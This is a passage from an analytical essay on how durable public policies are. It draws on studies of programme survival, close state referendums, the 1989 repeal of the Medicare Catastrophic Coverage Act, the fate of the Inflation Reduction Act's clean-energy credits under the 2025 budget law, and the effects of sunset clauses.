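Some Republicans had also changed their positions. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri voted for the 2025 budget law, but KCUR's *Sen. Hawley says he'd join Democrats to repeal limits on tax funding* (2026) reports that he would now vote with Democrats to repeal its limits on provider taxes because he fears for rural hospitals. This is the provider feedback that Campbell describes, but it came after the vote. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, though the result doesn't reveal how much Medicaid contributed.

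The 2025 budget law may also weaken future policy feedback by making the Medicaid expansion less attractive to states that have not joined. It reduced the federal contribution for states that expand Medicaid from 2026 onwards, and its new limits on provider taxes apply only to states with the expansion. Wisconsin Democrats campaigned on joining and won full control of the state government, but their governor-elect, David Crowley, is now looking for a solution within the state instead. The law's changes resemble what Pierson called systemic retrenchment, which makes later cuts easier.

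Anyone who wants to restore the old rules must get a new law through the same veto points that stopped the repeal in 2017. Hughes (2026), in *Repealing Big Beautiful Bill's healthcare provisions would cost $2T*, reports a conservative think tank's estimate that undoing the law's health provisions would cost 2 trillion dollars. More than 100 House Democrats asked for a spending bill due by 11 December to repeal the Medicaid work requirements, according to Common Dreams' *AOC, Sewell Lead Democrats Demanding Repeal of Medicaid Work Requirements*. From January 2027 their party will have 56 votes in the Senate, or 57 with Hawley on provider taxes, which is short of the sixty-vote threshold. They could avoid that threshold by using reconciliation, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. On election night, Trump posted a photograph of a red hat that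 said "Veto".

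## How often are adopted policies reversed?

Few laws face seven years of organised attempts at repeal, as the Affordable Care Act did. Ragusa notes in *Undoing Past Policies* that after every presidential election the new majority wants to repeal a list of its predecessors' laws, but only prominent laws with determined enemies make the list. Social Security is also a misleading example, because people cite it for having lasted.

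Even a complete list of the policies now in force would exaggerate how long policies last. Suppose a legislature creates ten programmes a year for fifty years. Half of them end after two years, and the rest are still running when the fifty years are over. A list of the programmes then in force would include 250 long-lived programmes and only 10 short-lived ones. Someone reading it might conclude that programmes almost never end, although nearly half of the 500 already have.

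### Are government agencies immortal?

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 27 (15 per cent) had gone by 1973. Dividing the 27 by all 421 agencies in his count gives about 6 per cent, but this understates the rate because the other 246 were created after 1923 and were counted only if they still existed in 1973.

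Kaufman's comparison of 1923 with 1973 also missed every agency that began and ended between those years, such as the Works Progress Administration, which lasted from 1935 to 1943 and gave jobs to millions of people during the Depression. David Lewis avoided this problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following agencies from their creation. He found that 62 per cent of the agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997, and that agencies were more likely to end when their political opponents gained power.

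Lewis's figure shows that agencies do end, but ending an agency is not the same as ending its policies. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave some of the commission's duties to a new board. In 1996, Congress ended AFDC, the cash benefit for poor families, but kept the department that had overseen it.

### The yearly risk to a federal programme

Researchers who study how long things last usually work with a hazard rate. For a policy, this is the chance that it will end during a given year if it was still in force when the year began. If 100 programmes start together, and 10 end in the first year and 9 in the second, the hazard rate is 10 per cent in both years, because only 90 were still in force when the second year began. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the share still in force after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

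Hazard rates also let researchers include programmes that are still running when a study ends, even though nobody knows how long they will last. If a programme was created in 2000 and is still running when the study stops in 2003, researchers can count it as having survived three years of risk, instead of leaving it out or treating it as permanent.

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed 2,059 federal domestic programmes between 1971 and 2003. During its first decade, a programme had about a 1 per cent chance of ending each year. Its chance of either ending or being restructured was 4 to 5 per cent a year. About 15 per cent of programmes ended within 20 years.

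At 4 to 5 per cent a year, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would end or change their structure within ten years. Most of that change is restructuring, which might mean that Congress corrected a programme's faults, merged it with another or did little more than rename it. Whether federal programmes look very durable or fairly easy to change depends on how much of this change one counts as reversal.

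Berry, Burden and Howell compared the party balance in each later Congress with the balance in the Congress that had created the programme. They found that programmes were at considerably greater risk of being ended when the party behind them had lost seats. This counts against any claim that a programme is safe once it exists. But partisan turnover does not necessarily remove failed policies, because a new majority may end a programme that works if its opponents created it, and keep a failing one of its own.

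The risk of a programme being ended also seems to have fallen somewhat with age. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year would have ended 18 per cent of programmes within 20 years, rather than the actual 15 per cent, though rounding could partly explain so small a gap. If programmes gradually acquire constituencies, their risk should fall, but the average risk can also fall when no individual programme becomes safer.

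Suppose half of all new programmes are fragile and have a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, while the other half are sturdy and have a 1 per cent chance. The average risk in the first year is 5.5 per cent. After twenty years, the average risk among the survivors is about 2.2 per cent, because most of the fragile programmes have ended. Each surviving programme is still as likely to end as it was in its first year, so a falling average does not by itself show that programmes become entrenched.

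*Persistent unilateral action* describes a similar selection effect in policies that American presidents make without Congress. These policies tend not to last as long as laws, partly because a later president can withdraw them alone. Another reason may be that presidents act alone when the groups that want a policy are too weak to get a law through Congress, and that weakness also makes the policy easier to withdraw. Some of these policies can still last through feedback, by changing which groups have power. The paper's example is the Obama Justice Department's lax stance on cannabis, which the Trump administration failed to reverse.

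### What happens after a close referendum

To separate the effect of adopting a policy from the strength it already had, a researcher needs to compare policies that were equally strong at the start, some of which passed and some of which failed. Zach Freitas-Groff looked for such policies in the 2023 working paper mentioned earlier, which covers more than 800 state policies. In the abstract on Marginal Revolution, he describes his results as the first systematic evidence of how persistent policy choices are.

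Freitas-Groff collected American state referendums since 1900 whose results fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which was usually half the vote. A proposal with 50.2 per cent of the vote is hardly more popular than one with 49.8 per cent, and rain in one city might have reversed either result, but only the first becomes law. He used a regression discontinuity design to estimate how much the chance that a policy is in force years later jumps at the threshold. Popularity changes only gradually around that point, so a sudden jump is probably the effect of passing.

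Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short account of Freitas-Groff's dissertation, reports that policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later than those that narrowly failed. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed.

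The gap would have been 100 points immediately after the votes. About 20 points of it disappeared because winning policies ended, and about 40 because losing proposals later became law, often within the first few years or decades. This evidence suggests that governments are more likely to adopt a policy they once narrowly rejected than to repeal one they narrowly approved.

Freitas-Groff's gap measures how much a vote changes later policy, which makes it better evidence of entrenchment than the share of policies that survive. Laws against homicide survive almost everywhere, but any one vote on them has little effect, because a state that rejected such a law would soon pass another.

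This evidence comes from close votes, however, and a popular policy might behave differently. Using a simulation in a later version of the paper, Freitas-Groff estimated that the effect after a century would be about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support, since they would be more likely to pass eventually anyway. His smaller samples of congressional bills and foreign referendums showed a broadly similar pattern. But failed proposals in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and something similar happened with state tax measures. A vote may have less lasting influence when politicians can settle on a smaller amount.

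### Declining attention as a rival explanation

Freitas-Groff attributes most of this persistence to declining attention. Campaigners usually get a proposal onto the ballot when interest in the issue is unusually high, and interest tends to return to normal after the vote. Reversing the result would take another petition and campaign, and few people still care enough to organise them.

Suppose a state narrowly votes for a deposit on drinks bottles. Ten years later, 60 per cent of voters would prefer to repeal it, but the law stays because the deposit is a minor nuisance and nobody will spend two million dollars on a petition. If the state had instead voted against the deposit and 60 per cent of voters now supported it, the same indifference would leave the state without one.

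The explanation fits several of his results. Passing a referendum had a less lasting effect when the issue had received more news coverage before the election cycle and when it directly affected more people, both signs that someone is likely to raise the issue again. The effect also persisted for referendums with large expected effects on the budget, so it was not limited to trivial policies. Obsolete laws that nobody had removed didn't explain the persistence, since leaving them out made the gap larger.

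He also found no evidence that living under a policy made voters more likely to support it, or that its support grew over time. This matters for whether persistence is a problem. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, and a majority of voters would now support 60 of the policies in each group. If 80 of the winners and 40 of the losers are in force, then at least 20 of the winners in force lack majority support, and at least 20 of the losers not in force have it. At least 40 of the 200 electorates therefore have an outcome that most voters don't want, and this minimum holds whatever share of the policies voters now support, as long as it is the same in both groups. All 200 could have the outcome their voters want only if passing a policy had made people more likely to want it.

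### Does the referendum evidence refute the constituency account?

At first sight, these findings seem to count against the argument that policies last because they create defenders. If that were the main reason, one would expect support for the winning policies to grow. The argument also can't easily explain why so many losing proposals stayed off the books for a century, since a policy that never took effect has no recipients to defend it. A failed proposal may leave an older policy's defenders in place, but declining attention is a single explanation for both why winning policies last and why losing proposals stay off the books.

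Yet a constituency can protect a policy without winning over the public. In the farm scheme from the first section, forty thousand recipients protect their payment through one agriculture committee while taxpayers ignore the matter, so a statewide opinion poll would show no growth in support. Public inattention is part of the constituency account too, since Olson's argument about concentrated interests depends on most people having too little at stake to act.

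The weaker persistence of policies that affect many people is only weak evidence against the policy feedback account. A rule that slightly affects five million people may have no organised defenders. The smaller gap between winning and losing proposals on these issues could also mean that losing proposals more often became law later, rather than that winning policies ended sooner.

The sample is also poorly suited to testing the account in its strongest form. Pierson's theory was developed for pensions and other programmes that pay people a large, regular sum for decades. State referendums cover a wide range of topics, and many, such as those on voting rules or the treatment of farm animals, create no group that receives money. Even if feedback were powerful in the few policies that pay substantial benefits, the average across all of them could be close to what attention alone would produce.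 Oklahoma voters approved the Medicaid expansion by about one percentage point in 2020. A proper test would need many such close votes on large benefits, but this one is too recent to show whether the policy will persist for decades.

A public review should be enough to end a bad policy that has lasted only because people stopped thinking about it, but if the policy has lasted because of its constituency, its supporters will defend it during the review. The 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act is a clear case of a constituency protecting a policy. Republicans had kept the Act at the centre of politics for seven years, so inattention can't explain why its main benefits survived. But the Act was among the most closely watched laws in the country, and the bottle deposit may be more typical.

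### One repeal, counted three ways

These studies disagree partly because they count different things. When Congress replaced AFDC with fixed grants to the states in 1996, a researcher counting agencies would have recorded no change, because the department survived. One counting programmes would have recorded an ending or a restructuring. Freitas-Groff asked whether a policy or a version of it was in force. By that test, cash aid for poor families arguably continued, although it ended for mothers who reached the new five-year limit.

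All three counts can miss smaller changes. Reducing the penalty for being uninsured to zero, for example, ended no agency or programme. Policy drift involves no decision that a researcher could date. Temporary tax provisions, which end unless Congress acts, need separate data.

A more basic problem is that these studies record whether a policy ended but not whether it had worked, so their rates don't measure practical reversibility. Suppose 15 of 100 programmes end within 20 years, as in Berry, Burden and Howell's data. If 15 of the 100 were failures and Congress ended exactly those, it would have ended every failure and kept every programme that worked. If 40 were failures, and Congress ended 10 of them along with 5 programmes that worked, three-quarters of the failures would still be running.

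## Why do some policies fail to win defenders?

In June 1988 Congress passed the largest expansion of Medicare since the programme began, then repealed it by the end of November 1989. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in American history. The law's supporters steered much of the money to Republican districts so that Republicans would protect it, but in 2025 the representatives of those districts voted to repeal much of it. Policy feedback protected neither law. The Medicare law provoked opposition among the people it covered, and the climate law's subsidies won it surprisingly few supporters.

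### Policies that weaken their own support

In self-undermining feedback, a policy's costs or failures weaken its own support. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver developed the idea because most researchers had studied only how policies strengthen themselves. They proposed three ways it could happen. A policy may impose unforeseen losses on people who are already organised. Politicians may win over loss-averse voters by drawing attention to a policy's losses. Or people may start to consider alternatives that nobody took seriously when the policy began.

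All of these could happen to the farm scheme from the first section. Suppose that in its third year, weeds from the unploughed land spread into neighbouring fields, and half the farmers' association turns against the payment. An opposition candidate campaigns in the villages that still flood. Engineers looking for alternatives find that a reservoir would protect those villages at half the scheme's cost.

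Oberlander and Weaver, in *Unraveling from Within?*, also identify two problems inside government. A programme that outgrows its funding worries finance officials, and an agency that fails in public loses its reputation and sometimes its best staff. They expect support to erode most when concentrated costs appear soon after enactment, when the beneficiaries are unorganised and when prominent politicians gain by calling the policy a loss. But lost support rarely ends a policy by itself. Where there are many veto points, opponents may be unable to repeal an unpopular policy, so its problems continue. A policy can also build and undermine its own support at the same time. The Affordable Care Act won over hospitals but provoked opposition with its individual mandate.

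### The thermostat model

Support for a policy can fall even if nothing has gone wrong with it. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. People ask for more spending when the government spends less than they want, and for less when it spends more. The change they ask for is the difference between the level they prefer and actual spending, so they stop asking once spending reaches that level.

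Suppose voters want to spend 100 million a year on flood prevention, and the farm scheme raises spending from 80 to 120 million. They wanted 20 million more before the scheme and want 20 million less after it, but their preferred level, *P*\*, is still 100 million. In self-undermining feedback, *P*\* falls. For example, voters who wanted to spend 120 million might see the weeds spreading and decide that 100 million is enough.

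A pollster who asked whether the government should spend more or less would get the same answer from both groups of voters. A cut of 20 million would satisfy the first group, but as the weeds spread after the cut, the second group might want less and less spending, until they wanted no scheme at all.

Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi point out that researchers have caused much confusion by calling both processes "negative feedback". The thermostat describes short-term adjustment, whereas Pierson's theory covers decades, so the two need not conflict. A public that keeps correcting small departures from a policy may hold it in place for a long time. *Beyond Positive and Negative* also objects that whether a policy's consequences are harmful is politically contested, since a large welfare state may look like a burden in one country and a safety net in another. People reviewing a trial policy could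 likewise disagree about which of its effects count as failures.

### The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act

In 1988, a long illness could still financially ruin an older American who had Medicare. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Backed by White House, Senators Vow Not to Repeal Catastrophic Care Program*, the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act covered unlimited hospital care after the patient had paid for the first day. It also capped what patients paid doctors and covered prescription drugs for the first time. The House passed it 328 to 72 and the Senate 86 to 11, as California Healthline's *When Health Repeal Was Catastrophic* reports.

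Congress normally spread the cost of social programmes across the population, but it made the 33 million people on Medicare pay for all of this one. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Sympathetic; Congress Outbid Him* describes the bargain behind that decision. President Reagan had proposed a small monthly fee for a more modest benefit. The AARP insisted on adding drug coverage and in return reluctantly agreed that only people on Medicare would pay.

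Everyone on Medicare paid 4 dollars a month in 1989, and the charge was due to rise to 10.20 dollars in 1993. The 40 per cent who owed federal income tax also had to pay a surtax of 15 per cent of their tax bill, up to 800 dollars for a single person and 1,600 for a couple. Congress called this surtax a "supplemental premium". The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported in March that the surtax rate would reach 28 per cent by 1993.

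For the other 60 per cent, about 20 million people, the new cover cost 48 dollars in the first year, but a single pensioner who owed 3,000 dollars in income tax would pay 498 dollars. According to another Los Angeles Times (1989) report, many people in that position already had private insurance that provided much of the same cover, so they faced a large bill for little extra cover.

The people who would pay the surtax noticed their loss before most others noticed a gain. The surtax first fell due in 1990, but anyone could calculate it from a tax return, and by March 1989 financial analysts expected many older people to rearrange their investments to avoid it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Medicare Tax Revolt of 1989*, a critical account from a conservative think tank, explains that the benefits would be phased in over several years. Hospital and nursing cover began in 1989, and the more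 expensive benefits were due later. Even the hospital cover was easy to overlook, because few people have a very long hospital stay in any one year.

Opponents organised quickly. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, a lobbying group chaired by a son of Franklin Roosevelt, campaigned against the law by mail. ACA Signups' *FLASHBACK* quotes a 1989 press report in which the group admitted that its mailings had sometimes distorted the facts. Oberlander and Weaver write that the financing confused even people who would have gained from the law. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with the Protests Over the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act* (1989) reports that by August AARP members were rebelling against their leaders and members of Congress had introduced about 30 bills to repeal or change the law. Social Security and Medicare had helped to make older Americans an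 organised political force, and many used that strength to oppose a new benefit.

The Senate Finance Committee considered a compromise that would have lowered the maximum surtax to 585 dollars. In October 1989 the House instead voted 360 to 66 for repeal. Even allowing for new members, most of those 360 must have voted for the law the year before. The Senate rejected full repeal, 73 to 26, then voted 99 to 0 to drop the surtax and keep only the hospital benefits, funded by a flat premium. The Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Care Rescued in Senate* quotes John McCain, who proposed this plan, saying that older people's anger was about the surtax. The House refused the plan again on 21 November, 352 to 63, and the Senate gave way. Congress ended the new Medicare benefits and refunded any surtax already paid.

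The law lost its support because of how its benefits were paid for. The thermostat model doesn't explain this well. If older people had simply wanted the government to do less, they would have objected to the benefits, but benefits such as unlimited hospital care were still popular in March 1989.

The episode shows that Congress, despite all its veto points, can reverse a major social programme within 18 months. But nobody could have known by then whether the programme worked, because most of its benefits had not begun. About 20 million people lost cover that was a bargain for them, and they did little to save it. Oberlander and Weaver contrast the programme with Medicare itself, which gave older people large benefits at once and drew on payroll taxes from people still working. Five years after Medicare's enactment in 1965, few politicians could imagine repealing it.

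### The plan to protect the climate law

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was much less likely to provoke a tax revolt, because it subsidised clean energy instead of charging people for pollution. Its main tax credits for clean electricity and manufacturing would cost an estimated 198 billion dollars over ten years. Officials hoped that factories in Republican districts would make the law hard to repeal. One of President Biden's economic advisers recalls trying to create "the maximum political constituency" (Olorunnipa, *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*). Biden predicted in December 2024 that undoing the investments would be politically damaging.

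Clean-energy investment went where the designers of the Inflation Reduction Act wanted it to go. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy*, counted $421 billion of private clean-energy investment announced between August 2022 and September 2024. About $327 billion, or 78 per cent, was in Republican-held districts. Republicans had a very small House majority, so a few defections could have stopped a repeal.

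Mihan and Fankhauser scored each House Republican on investment in the member's district, the competitiveness of the seat and the member's environmental record. They identified 32 who might oppose large-scale repeal. Fourteen of them had signed a letter in August 2024 asking the Speaker to keep the credits. Mihan and Fankhauser warned that party leaders might still persuade some of the signatories to vote for repeal.

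In their data, only two of the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most investment had signed the letter, and 23 of the 25 held seats that analysts rated as solidly Republican. Richard Hudson's North Carolina district had received the most, 12.8 billion dollars, but he had not signed. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania was among the 32 who had signed, although his district had no recorded investment. Most of the largest investments had gone to places where a Republican had more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democratic opponent.

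The House passed the final version of the 2025 budget law on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. Of the 32 possible opponents, only Fitzpatrick voted against it, citing its Medicaid cuts. Olorunnipa reports that Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from the manufacturing credit. All 17 had supported the bill.

### Which credits survived

The 2025 budget law ended most of the incentives for wind and solar power. New projects could still qualify only if they started construction by mid-2026 or were running by the end of 2027. The law also ended household credits for electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept their credits for several more years, and Congress kept most of the manufacturing credit but cut off wind components early. The 17 Republicans therefore did not vote to abolish the credit that had brought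 the factories, though ending the subsidy for electric cars reduced demand for what some of those factories made.

A few Republicans wrote letters or spoke publicly in defence of the credits, and others worked in private to soften the cuts. Hours before the Senate vote, the bill's drafters dropped a proposed tax on some wind and solar projects. This suggests concentrated interests had some influence. The credits for nuclear and geothermal power may have survived because they had better advocates, or because President Trump, who had aimed his attacks at wind, solar and electric cars, disliked them less.

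### Who received credit for the projects

Voters will defend a policy for the sake of a local factory only if they connect the factory to the policy. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) studied that connection in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, using three online surveys of 5,026 American adults in 2024. They asked whether people had seen new clean-energy investments in their community and, in two of the surveys, how responsible various politicians were for such investments in the respondent's state. They also measured how far each person lived from a new project and compared people within the same state, adjusting for party, income and local economic conditions.

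Only 27 per cent of respondents had noticed a project. The fifth who lived nearest to one were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed than the fifth who lived farthest away, but they were no more likely to hold Biden responsible. The study could have missed a small effect, though it rules out one larger than about 7 points.

Nationally, 41 per cent of respondents called Biden very or extremely responsible. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that 49 per cent said the same of their governor. Republicans were much more likely to credit their governor than Biden (46 to 31 per cent), and even Democrats credited the two about equally (55 and 53 per cent).

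Gazmararian and colleagues also collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors commented on more of these projects than the White House did, and they continued after the White House began commenting less. Republican governors commented on 59 per cent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies mostly thanked governors and local officials. In its comments, the administration mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which some Republicans had supported, more often than the Inflation Reduction Act. The researchers suspect it feared turning the projects into a partisan issue.

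The survey question was about investment in "your state", which may have favoured governors. It was also about politicians rather than the tax credits, and someone could credit a governor and still want Congress to keep the subsidy. But people who think their governor brought the factory have little reason to call their member of Congress when the subsidy is threatened. The surveys also came before the repeal, and a credible threat of repeal might have made more people notice what they stood to lose.

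Owning equipment that a policy supports doesn't seem to change people's politics much. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes* followed households in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom over several years. People who started living with solar panels did not become more interested in politics or change their party identification, though they might still defend a solar subsidy without changing party.

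### Two towns with battery factories

In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared presidential voting in counties that gained clean-energy factories under Biden with voting in similar counties that didn't. They ran three statistical models on each of three sets of counties, and all nine estimates of the factories' effect on the 2024 Democratic vote were close to zero.

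That result is better evidence about the Democratic Party than about the tax credits. People can want to keep a policy without rewarding the party that passed it. Galvin and Thurston (2017), in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, give the example of Social Security, which older Republicans and Democrats both support strongly. In a 2010 poll, 95 per cent of AARP members thought it important for candidates to promise to protect the program.

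For their case studies, Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed people near two Ford battery factories, in Calhoun County, Michigan, and Hardin County, Kentucky. Ford and its partner projected 1,700 jobs in Michigan, or one for every 78 residents, and 5,000 in Kentucky, or one for every 22. Nearly all the interviewees valued the jobs, but most thought that state money had mattered more than federal money and that the factories would go ahead whatever Congress did.

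They were partly right, since Ford had announced the Kentucky factory in 2021, before the Inflation Reduction Act existed, but they were too confident. In December 2025 Ford said it would shift both factories away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

Leaders of the electrical and construction unions saw how much depended on federal policy, but one of them struggled to convince his members that the Trump administration would cut policies that helped them. Building workers also move from job to job, so they tend to be more loyal to their union than to any one site. The people who would run the factories were even harder to organise, because many had not yet been hired and did not live nearby.

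Opponents of the Michigan factory already lived beside it. In August 2024, three challengers in Marshall Township, where the site is, campaigned against the incumbents' support for the project and won the posts of treasurer and both trustees by wide margins. The Kentucky site provoked no similar revolt. The state had bought the land two decades earlier, and the surrounding community had no elected officials of its own for opponents to vote out.

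### Why the credits had so little protection

The law might have been repealed even if it had passed earlier. Many of the projects had not broken ground by 2025, and more time would have given the factories more employees, who might have organised. But Gazmararian and colleagues found that people near factories already in operation were no more likely to credit Biden. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing the law earlier would have helped, because the two factories they studied were already under way for other reasons.

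Weak attribution explains why voters were so quiet, but not why companies behaved as they did, since they knew exactly what each credit was worth. E2, a business group that supports environmental policy, counted about 400 large projects that stood to lose incentives, with $132 billion of investment and 120,000 jobs. Firms were a constituency for the credits and may have saved some of them, but they couldn't stop the bill.

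Party discipline is the best explanation for the bill's passage. The same law made deep cuts to Medicaid, even though its benefits are far better known and hospitals lobbied hard. Republicans who were prepared to cut Medicaid would probably not have been swayed by clearer signs outside battery factories. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina criticised both the Medicaid cuts and the energy provisions. Trump attacked him publicly, and Tillis announced that he would not run again. The package also included tax cuts that Republicans badly wanted, so a vote for it doesn't prove that a member would have ended the credits in a separate vote.

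Attribution still affected how Congress cut each programme. Congress cut Medicaid indirectly and after a delay, but ended most wind and solar credits openly and on a short deadline. A Republican who defied Trump over the credits would have taken a serious risk for voters who mostly didn't know the credits had benefited them.

Claiming more credit might not have solved the problem. Galvin and Thurston argue that the more closely voters associate a policy with one party, the more vulnerable it is when the other party wins. If the White House had put Biden's name on every factory, more people would have known where the money came from, but Republicans would also have had more reason to oppose the spending.

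The table draws on these cases and earlier ones. No single condition determines the outcome, since Medicaid had several of the favourable conditions and Congress still cut it in 2025.

| Condition | Effect on a durable constituency | Case |
|---|---|---|
| People receive a large, regular benefit and know it comes from the government | Favours | Social Security |
| An organisation already represents the recipients | Favours if they gain, harms if they lose | AARP and Social Security; the 1989 revolt over Medicare |
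| States and providers depend on the money | Favours | The Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion |
| Costs are visible before most benefits arrive | Prevents | Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act |
| The people who pay already have much of the benefit | Prevents | Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act |
| Voters credit someone other than those who made the policy | Prevents | Inflation Reduction Act credits |
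| Future beneficiaries are not yet hired or living nearby | Prevents | Ford's battery factory in Michigan |
| Legislators fear their party more than their district's voters | Weakens even an existing constituency | The 2025 budget law |

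## Do end dates and trial periods keep a policy reversible?

Congress had to pass a new law to end Medicare's catastrophic-care benefits in 1989. If the 1988 act had carried a two-year sunset clause, opponents would only have had to block its renewal. The difference a sunset clause makes depends on how much harder it is to pass a law than to block one.

### Who has to win the vote

Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each support a policy with probability *p*, independently. A policy with no end date survives unless all three want to end it, so its chance of surviving is 1 − (1 − *p*)^3. A policy that has reached its end date survives only if all three want to renew it, so its chance of surviving is *p*^3.

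If a policy has clearly failed and *p* has fallen to 0.2, it has a 49 per cent chance of surviving without an end date, but less than 1 per cent with one. If it works well and *p* is 0.8, the chances are 99 per cent and 51 per cent respectively. In this example, an end date removes nearly all the failed policies and about half the successful ones. In practice, an end date makes less difference, because one party often controls all three institutions and politicians bargain with one another.

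Gersen compares the political effort that temporary and permanent laws require of their supporters. Supporters of any law must first get it enacted and then protect it from repeal and amendment. In the year a temporary law expires, its supporters have to work harder than those of a permanent law, because passing a law again is almost certainly harder than blocking a repeal. Shortly before that, they have less work to do, because opponents have little reason to fight for repeal when the law is about to end anyway. If the end date is ten years away, both sides should at first behave much as they would if the law were permanent. Gersen adds that although temporary laws are easier to get rid of, they seem to be harder to stop from passing, though his evidence for this is only anecdotal.

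One argument for temporary laws is that legislators decide twice and know more the second time. Venture capitalists finance new companies in stages for a similar reason. Lobbyists who will need a renewal in three years also have more reason to be honest now, since legislators can punish them later. These benefits are greatest when the first decision is likely to be wrong.

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that end dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Tax laws often have end dates because budget rules count the cost of a temporary tax cut only until it expires. In *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, Fagan and Faure (2012) find her argument compelling for tax law but think she applies it too broadly.

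### Evidence from many policies

The ideal test would compare many temporary laws with similar permanent ones. The closest large study is of tax breaks, which many observers had thought almost impossible to remove. Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, added tax breaks to the data on federal programmes that Berry, Burden and Howell had collected. His summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *Getting Rid of Tax Breaks is Not Impossible*, covers 132 tax breaks and 1,953 other programmes created between 1974 and 2003. His model predicted that after ten years a tax break was 4.3 times more likely to be eliminated than another programme. This held even when he left out the many breaks that Congress abolished in its 1986 tax reform. Still, 68 per cent of the tax breaks survived the whole period.

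End dates might account for part of this difference. Gersen notes that since the late 1970s Congress has passed a group of tax provisions, called extenders, for short terms and renewed them periodically. Some of the breaks that ended may simply have expired. But Haselswerdt compared tax breaks with spending programmes, not temporary laws with permanent ones, and he suggests other reasons. Few officials' jobs depend on a tax break, for example, and the Treasury often dislikes tax breaks because they reduce revenue.

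Haselswerdt also found that tax breaks for businesses and the wealthy were less durable than those that helped much of the public. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small, well-organised groups are best at defending a policy. His dissertation, *The Politics of Tax Expenditures*, includes case studies in which legislators sometimes cared more about avoiding public blame than about protecting favoured industries. A trial policy with millions of beneficiaries might therefore be harder to end than one that benefits a few firms.

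In 1976 an American state became the first to pass a law that would close agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them after a review. About half the states followed. Gersen cites Guido Calabresi's 1982 judgement that these laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. But an end date can change a policy without ending it. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, an account of research for the Mercatus Center, describes the reviews as a bargaining tool, because the threat of expiry gives a legislature influence over what an agency does.

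An end date might also persuade people to accept a policy they would otherwise oppose. Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested this in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, in an experiment with 1,639 American adults. Each read a liberal, conservative or neutral version of a law on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid. The law had no end date, an ordinary sunset clause, or a sunset clause that depended on an evaluation, which is close to provisional adoption. Neither clause raised support overall.

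Both clauses made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromised. They asked ordinary adults about two subjects, so legislators might respond differently. Still, the results suggest that a promise to reconsider a policy may win over some of its opponents without making it more popular overall.

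### Tax cuts that outlasted their end dates

Congress passed large tax cuts under President George W. Bush in 2001 and 2003. It used reconciliation, whose rules made it difficult to increase deficits beyond a ten-year period. By 2006, it had set nearly all the cuts to expire at the end of 2010. President Obama wanted to end the cuts for high earners but keep the rest. Republicans insisted on keeping them all, and the economy was weak, so he agreed to extend them all for two years.

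The cuts expired at the end of 2012. The next day, Congress voted to make most of them permanent for individuals with incomes up to $400,000 and couples up to $450,000. Above those incomes, the top tax rate returned to 39.6 per cent. Republicans controlled the House and would probably not have passed a separate bill to raise that rate. The end date therefore seems to have produced a partial reversal, though Congress kept most of the policy.

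The 2017 tax law made its main corporate tax cut permanent but set 23 sections reducing individual taxes to expire in December 2025, by Underhill and Ayres's count. The end dates lowered the law's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said at the time that a later Congress would probably renew the individual cuts, and the 2025 budget law made most of them permanent.

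Sunset clauses don't always make Congress count the full cost of extending a temporary law, though their supporters often argue that they do. When Congress passed temporary tax cuts in 2017, it left the years after 2025 out of the official cost. In 2025, Senate Republicans compared the extension with the tax rates then in force instead of with the increase already scheduled in law. By that method, extending the cuts cost nothing, so the Senate again left out the cost of the later years.

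Congress also renews tax provisions in packages, which can protect the weaker ones. *Failure to Govern*, a critical account from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that a popular tax break for small brewers and distillers helped protect a long list of less justified subsidies. An end date produces little scrutiny of a policy if legislators vote on thirty policies at once.

If the individual tax cuts had expired, most taxpayers would have paid more. In the 2024 campaign, even the Democratic candidate for president promised not to raise taxes on anyone earning less than $400,000 a year. Their sponsors wanted the cuts to be permanent and used end dates to satisfy budget rules, not to try out the policy. The renewals are therefore weak evidence of how Congress would treat a policy it had doubts about.

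### Benefits that lapsed

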